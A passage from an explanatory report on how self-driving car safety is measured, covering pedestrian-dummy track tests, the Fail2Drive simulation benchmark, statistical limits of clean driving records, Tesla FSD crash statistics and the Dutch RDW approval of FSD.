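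A rating organisation could check whether a car was designed too narrowly around the test by choosing some conditions at random on the day, such as the dummy's clothing, walking speed or starting point. A car that had learned the general task should perform almost as well as it does in the fixed scenarios. However, two cars would no longer face the same test, which makes the ratings harder to compare and easier for a manufacturer to dispute. Basing the rating on the fixed scenarios and publishing the random results separately would avoid most of that problem.

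Another limitation is that the dummy walks upright, in a straight line and at a constant speed. It never hesitates, turns back, looks at the car or pushes a bicycle. The test can therefore overstate or understate how well the car would avoid a real pedestrian, who may be less predictable but may also see the car and stop. And if a model learned only from pictures of people, it might not recognize a dummy on a platform, so a car that hits the dummy might still have braked for a person.

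A test can also leave out a whole type of place. *Zeus* (Burnett, Qian and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving car that University of Toronto students built for a competition, which they won in both of its first two years. In the 2019 round, held in a mock town in Michigan, the pedestrian dummies stood beside marked crosswalks and at intersections with flashing red lights. A car had to stop for a waiting dummy and let it cross, but had to drive on if the dummy stayed still for more than five seconds.

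Software that looked for pedestrians only at crosswalks and intersections could have met those requirements, so a good score in that challenge would have been no evidence of how a car would respond to someone crossing in the middle of a block. Nothing suggests that the students' software was limited in this way, and their car was a research project with lidar, not a consumer product. NHTSA's test has the opposite bias, because its dummy crosses in front of the car without any of the markings or signals found in a town.

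### Evidence from real crashes

The main argument for track tests is that they are repeatable. AAA could compare cars six years apart because the dummy, its speed and its path had stayed nearly the same. Crash reports don't allow such a comparison. Track tests also uncover faults before anyone is hurt. Without the IIHS study, investigators might have discovered the problem with reflective strips only after several road workers had been hit, if at all.

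Track test results also agree with crash data from the road. Kidd and Spivey cite 2022 research which found that automatic emergency braking with pedestrian detection reduces the rate of police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27%, but found no such benefit at night on unlit roads. In AAA's 2019 tests, the systems likewise had some success by day and none in the dark. This agreement suggests that how a car brakes for a dummy is related to how it brakes for people.

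The missing benefit at night is serious. According to preliminary figures that AAA cites, 7,318 pedestrians died in crashes in the United States in 2023, about 77% of them at night. A system that doesn't help at night can prevent many crashes and still do little to prevent most pedestrian deaths.

IIHS says that carmakers are already working on the problem because its ratings now emphasise performance at night, and the rise from 0% to 60% in AAA's tests is consistent with that. The ratings probably contributed, but cameras and software were improving anyway, and there is no comparable group of unrated cars to isolate the ratings' effect. The 27% estimate comes from research published before any of the cars in the 2025 tests were built, so it can't establish how many night-time crashes the newer systems prevent. Total deaths fell by 5.4% in 2023 but were still 14% higher than in 2019. They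 can't establish the newer systems' effect either, because they also depend on traffic, speed and street lighting, and most cars on the road are several years old.

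## What simulation and road mileage reveal

A track test repeats a handful of scenes a few times each. To cover more situations, developers run the driving software in a simulator, or drive many miles and count what goes wrong. Once a product is on sale, crash reports and regulators' reviews add to the evidence.

### Testing in a simulator

The simulator draws a scene as the car's cameras would record it, sends the images to the driving software and moves a simulated car as the software commands. Each new image depends on what the car has just done, so a late decision can end in a simulated collision, whereas a test on recorded images can only count wrong answers.

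The simplest use of simulation is to change one feature of a scene and keep everything else the same. Engineers could take a scene in which the car stops for a person on a crosswalk, delete the stripes and run it again. If the car now drives on, removing the stripes caused the change. On a real street, the light, the traffic and the pedestrian would all have changed between the two runs.

A simulation test written by hand covers only the changes someone thought of. To find other failures, engineers can describe the scene with numbers, such as the pedestrian's speed, starting point and brightness of clothing, and have a search program vary them. The program scores each run by how close the car came to the pedestrian, then makes further changes to the settings that produced the nearest misses. Trying every combination is rarely possible, since ten properties with ten values each would take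 317 years at one run per second. A search is much faster when settings similar to those that cause a collision produce near misses, but it can overlook a failure when they don't. It can also find collisions that no driver could avoid, such as when a person steps out two metres ahead of the car.

A list of failures doesn't show how often they would happen. Let *p(s)* be the share of real crossings that are of kind *s*, and *f(s)* the share of simulated runs of that kind in which the car hits the person. The overall probability is:

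P(collision) = Σ p(s) · f(s)

Suppose someone pushes a bicycle across an unlit road in 1 of every 100,000 crossings, and the car hits this person in 300 of 1,000 simulated runs. This kind of crossing then adds 0.3 × 1/100,000, or 3 collisions per million crossings. Simulating crossings at random would take about a million runs to produce those three collisions, so concentrating on the dangerous kind saves a lot of computing. But the frequency of such crossings, *p(s)*, has to come from real roads. If they are ten times as common as assumed, the estimate is ten times too low, and the simulation would not reveal the error.

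### Fail2Drive

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures how changing a single feature of a scene affects driving models. It uses 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, the most common simulator in driving research. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains only what CARLA normally offers, while the other adds something absent from the models' training. The 17 kinds of change include animals crossing instead of people, parked cars at odd angles and a car ahead that brakes without brake lights.

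The table shows the share of routes that each program completed successfully, averaged over three sets of runs. The first seven programs are learned models. PlanT 2.0 received the true positions of surrounding objects from the simulator, while the other six used cameras, and TransFuser++ also used lidar. The program in the last row follows hand-written rules and also received the true positions.

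| Program | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Hand-written rules | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The learned models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms. In absolute terms, their average success rate fell from 63% to 48%. The hand-written program's results show that a car could complete nearly all of the changed routes, but they aren't evidence that written rules cope better with surprises, because the researchers had extended the program's rules to cover the new scenes.

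The researchers grouped the results for the four best models by what each change required of the car, using a score that combines success with driving quality. The score fell by 54% when the car had to do something unfamiliar, such as wait at a fully blocked road, by 34% when it had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by only 7% when it had to slow down for something unfamiliar. Objects the car should have ignored, such as a crowd on the pavement, made little difference.

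Some of the worst results came when a small group of people walked along the car's own lane. SimLingo's score dropped from 98.5 to 19.7 out of 100, and it hit someone in 87% of the runs. SimLingo can also describe in words what it is doing, and it often described following a car or cyclist that did not exist.

PlanT failed even though the simulator gave it the position of every object, so better perception alone would not have been enough. At roadworks, its score fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign. It had apparently learned to change lanes for cones rather than for a blocked lane. TransFuser++ failed in the same way when the sign was missing. All four models, even TransFuser++ with its lidar, drove into a wall across the road, usually one printed with a picture of a road.

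A crossing animal was easier because the car only had to brake as it would for a person. The two models whose detections the researchers examined reacted correctly more often to deer and zebras, which have long legs, than to pigs and crocodiles. The researchers did not include a comparison of the same person on and away from a crosswalk among their 17 changes, but they have published their tools, so others could probably add one.

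### Whether FSD would behave alike

Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation. They argue that doing well in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on real roads. The claim of necessity is doubtful for a product such as FSD. A model trained on real video could fail in CARLA because the simulator's graphics differ from its training data, and still handle the real scene.

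The models in the study learned to drive in the CARLA simulator, where the same few objects recur and pedestrians appear only when they matter to the task. Tesla trains FSD on far more varied recordings, so it may depend less on such coincidences, though it may have learned others. Tesla doesn't release the model, so outsiders can't test it on the paired routes.

### What a clean record proves

Driving on real roads removes the doubt about realism, but serious failures are so rare that a long clean record may prove little. Suppose a car fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

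(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n runs without a failure, 3/n approximates the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The exact calculation gives a limit of 14% after twenty such runs and 45% after five. The Camry that avoided AAA's dummy in all five runs of a condition could therefore still hit it up to 45% of the time in that condition.

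*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they have a lower death rate than human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show a lower rate with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the human death rate per mile). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died, the developer would need about 435 million miles.

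Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before a car goes on sale.

At 34 million miles a day, Tesla's customers would cover 275 million miles in about eight days, so the company has plenty of miles. But customers drive them after release, with a person supervising in each car.

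### When the bound lapses

The calculation assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the mix of conditions in which people will use the car. In an invented example, a car passes 30,000 pedestrians without a failure, so the bound on its failure rate is 3/30,000, or 0.01%. Only 300 of those pedestrians were crossing away from a crosswalk, so the bound for that group is 3/300, or 1%. In a town where 30% of pedestrians cross that way, the car's clean record is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3% across all pedestrians, thirty times the original bound.

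Repeating the same drive adds less evidence of safety than the number of trips suggests. Uber's vehicles had driven their route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. Even if those trips had been independent, they would have ruled out only a death rate above about one in 17,000 trips. Few of them can have included someone pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

Each software update also weakens the evidence from earlier miles, because a change that corrects one fault can introduce another. Strictly, the mileage count restarts with every version. A developer can argue that most of the behaviour carries over, but can't prove it with miles driven on older versions.

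### Tesla's clean record in Europe

Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, reports no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance" in the company's European test driving. It lists the distance as 793,000 miles in one place and 993,940 in another. The table applies the bound to the larger figure, which Tesla splits by road type. The last column gives the rate of major collisions for European customers driving newer Teslas by hand.

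| Type of road | FSD miles without a collision | Upper bound per million miles | Driving by hand, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 550,000 | 5.4 | 0.12 |
| Main through roads | 150,000 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Busy town streets | 240,000 | 12 | 0.45 |
| Local streets | 60,000 | 50 | 0.62 |

On every type of road, FSD could be more than 25 times as likely to crash as a customer driving by hand and still have a fair chance of completing these miles without a major collision. It could also be much safer. At the customers' crash rates, the same miles would have produced about 0.25 major collisions on average, so customers would probably have had none either. Tesla's trained drivers also drove about two million miles by hand in Europe without a collision. FSD would need about 26 million collision-free highway miles to bring the upper bound on its highway crash rate down to the customers'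 rate.

Tesla also drove fixed routes in six European cities, 611 times in all, and scored the car each time it reached a feature such as a roundabout or a crosswalk. The safety driver had to take over in 161 of 47,474 crosswalk tests, about 1 in 295. Each drive included 78 crosswalk tests on average, but because the drives repeated the same routes, the tests probably cover fewer than 500 different crosswalks.

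These results provide very little evidence of how the car responds to a pedestrian in the middle of a block. Tesla's scenarios include crosswalks, school zones and places where the car must yield to people on a sidewalk, but no crossing away from a crosswalk. The company counted a takeover only if it happened during one of the planned scenarios, so the score would not change if the safety driver braked for someone who stepped out outside those scenarios.

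### What Tesla's American figures count

Tesla reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles driven with FSD on in North America, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Electrek reports that Tesla compares this with one every 660,000 miles for the average American driver, which makes FSD look eight times as safe. With 830 collisions, chance could change the FSD rate by only about 7% either way, so the dispute is about what the two rates measure.

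Tesla calls a collision major if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys, and minor if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Most pedestrian crashes would probably meet neither definition. A two-tonne car that hits a 75-kilogram person at 40 km/h loses about 1.5 km/h from the impact, and full braking slows it by only about 5 km/h more in those 150 milliseconds. Unless an airbag deployed, the car could kill someone and the crash would not be counted in either category. Tesla notes that federal records of fatal crashes include some "non-deployment or difficult-to-detect incidents".

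The figure for the average driver uses a broader definition of a crash. Tesla divided the miles driven by all American vehicles by the estimated number of vehicles in police-reported crashes that left at least one passenger vehicle needing a tow. A car can need a tow even if no airbag deployed, so the average includes crashes that Tesla leaves out of its own count. It also covers trucks, motorcycles and cars whose average age is more than 12 years. Tesla produced its separate averages for highways and other roads by splitting the national figure using ratios from its own cars, so they are not independent measurements.

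### Comparing Teslas with Teslas

Tesla's evidence for Europe contains a better comparison, between FSD and newer Teslas driven manually with functions such as automatic emergency braking. It uses major collisions per million miles in North America from January to October 2025.

| Type of road | FSD | By hand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Main through roads | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
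| Busy town streets | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local streets | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |

Across all roads, the rate was 61% lower with FSD than with manual driving. Part of the difference arose because highways, the safest type of road, made up 63% of FSD miles but only 46% of manual miles. If FSD had kept its rate on each type of road but driven the same mix of roads as manual drivers, its overall rate would have been 48% lower than theirs.

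Drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and those choices alone could produce a difference as large as a factor of about two. Suppose FSD has no effect on safety, and the hardest tenth of all miles, such as those in heavy rain or roadworks, produces half of all crashes. If drivers use FSD for a fifth of their miles and never for the hardest tenth, the crash rate with FSD will be exactly half the rate for manual driving. This example doesn't show that such choices do explain Tesla's result. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and describes its results as associations, not causal estimates.

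Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* raises this objection and several others against an earlier version of the figures. People who pay for FSD may be more careful drivers or live near better roads. Tesla publishes no separate figure for deaths. It also attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on during the last five seconds, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes control six seconds before a crash and can't prevent it, Tesla's method leaves the crash out of FSD's total and adds it to the total for manual driving, both of which make FSD look better. The number of crashes that fall between the two cutoffs is unknown.

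Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than driving without it. The comparison by type of road answers part of his criticism because it compares Teslas only with other Teslas and separates highways from town streets. It still measures how the software and the supervising driver perform together, which is what matters to an owner deciding whether to switch FSD on.

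### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis give more direct evidence about software, because nobody in the car can correct it or switch it off for a difficult stretch. Koopman reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 79% fewer crashes with airbag deployment than human drivers. He considers the human benchmark behind this figure much more nuanced than Tesla's, and cites a January 2025 journal paper as a sign that better methods of comparison exist. The figure still comes from the company itself and applies only to the areas where Waymo chooses to operate. It also can't be applied to FSD, because Waymo's cars have lidar and radar and drive in mapped areas.

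Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, had 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles up to February 2026, a rate Electrek puts at about four times that of human drivers in similar conditions. With only 14 crashes, the true rate could be roughly half or nearly double the observed one. The comparison may also be unfair to Tesla, because companies have to report minor contacts that an ordinary driver would never report to the police, and NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported. Critics object to the same kind of mismatch in comparisons that favour Tesla.

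### Reports after release

Koopman notes that makers of cars with driver assistance must report certain crashes to NHTSA, including those with injuries and deaths. A crash with a pedestrian should therefore appear in the reports even if no airbag deployed. The reports don't include the miles driven without a crash, so they can't be used to calculate a crash rate. They are more useful for identifying a type of failure, because a few cases can be enough. NHTSA opened its investigation of FSD in poor visibility, for example, after only four crashes.

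Outsiders learn less from the reports than the agency does. Koopman writes that Tesla has relevant details withheld from the public versions to an extent that no other company does. He also recalls that in the lawsuit over the Key Largo crash, Tesla claimed not to have a crash record that its car had sent.

### Approval in the Netherlands

A regulator can demand data before a product goes on sale. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in Europe to approve FSD, after 18 months of tests on a track and on public roads. The approval relied on Article 39, an EU provision for new technology that existing rules don't allow. Tesla had asked for five exemptions, including permission for the car to start manoeuvres by itself while the driver's hands are off the wheel and to exceed the speed limit to match traffic.

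RDW said that correct use of the system "makes a positive contribution to road safety" (CBS News, *Tesla owners approved to use self-driving features in Netherlands*). It also said that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable (CNA, *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe*). If so, the billions of American miles are weak evidence about the European version, which has only the short record described above.

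Tesla used the American figures in its campaign for approval anyway. It sent RDW a link to them in 2024, and in 2026 it sent Swedish regulators a presentation claiming that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators*, a Reuters investigation. That number is based on the assumption that a Tesla at least seven times as safe replaces every American vehicle, including trucks and motorcycles. Ten of the 11 traffic safety researchers Reuters consulted criticized the statistics, according to Gore-Langton (2026) in *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*. The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval.

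RDW denied that Tesla had misled it, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). It told Reuters that it doesn't rely on marketing claims and had tested and audited the data Tesla collected. It didn't say what those data measured. Tesla says the audit lasted several months and checked, among other things, whether FSD had been on in each collision. Such an audit can correct a wrong count, but it can't remove the effect of drivers choosing easier miles for FSD, which skews the comparison even if the records are accurate.

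Tesla's evidence also compares American FSD with Europeans driving newer Teslas by hand. The company writes that FSD had a lower rate of major collisions on every type of road, but its table lists 0.118 per million miles for FSD on highways and 0.117 for the Europeans. On local streets, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The comparison puts FSD at a disadvantage, because people driving Teslas by hand also crash more often in North America than in Europe.

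By June drivers could also use FSD in Lithuania, Estonia, Belgium and Denmark, according to ClubAlfa's *Tesla, l'FSD e i numeri che non tornano*. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, asked other governments not to recognise the Dutch approval and sent RDW nine questions, including one about how it had taken the American investigations into account. EU-wide approval needs votes from 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. In October, Schröder (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD in Europa* that the vote could come in December and that internal emails showed Tesla pressuring RDW during its review.

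In November, after FSD's approval, RDW agreed to Tesla's request to cut the margin by which FSD may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Tesla had defended letting FSD exceed the limit with 708 samples of European driving above it, in which FSD almost never went faster than the fastest car around it. Keeping up with traffic is a weak defence where a pedestrian might step out, because a car travelling 50% above the limit needs 2.25 times the braking distance it would need at the limit, compared with 1.21 times at 10% above.
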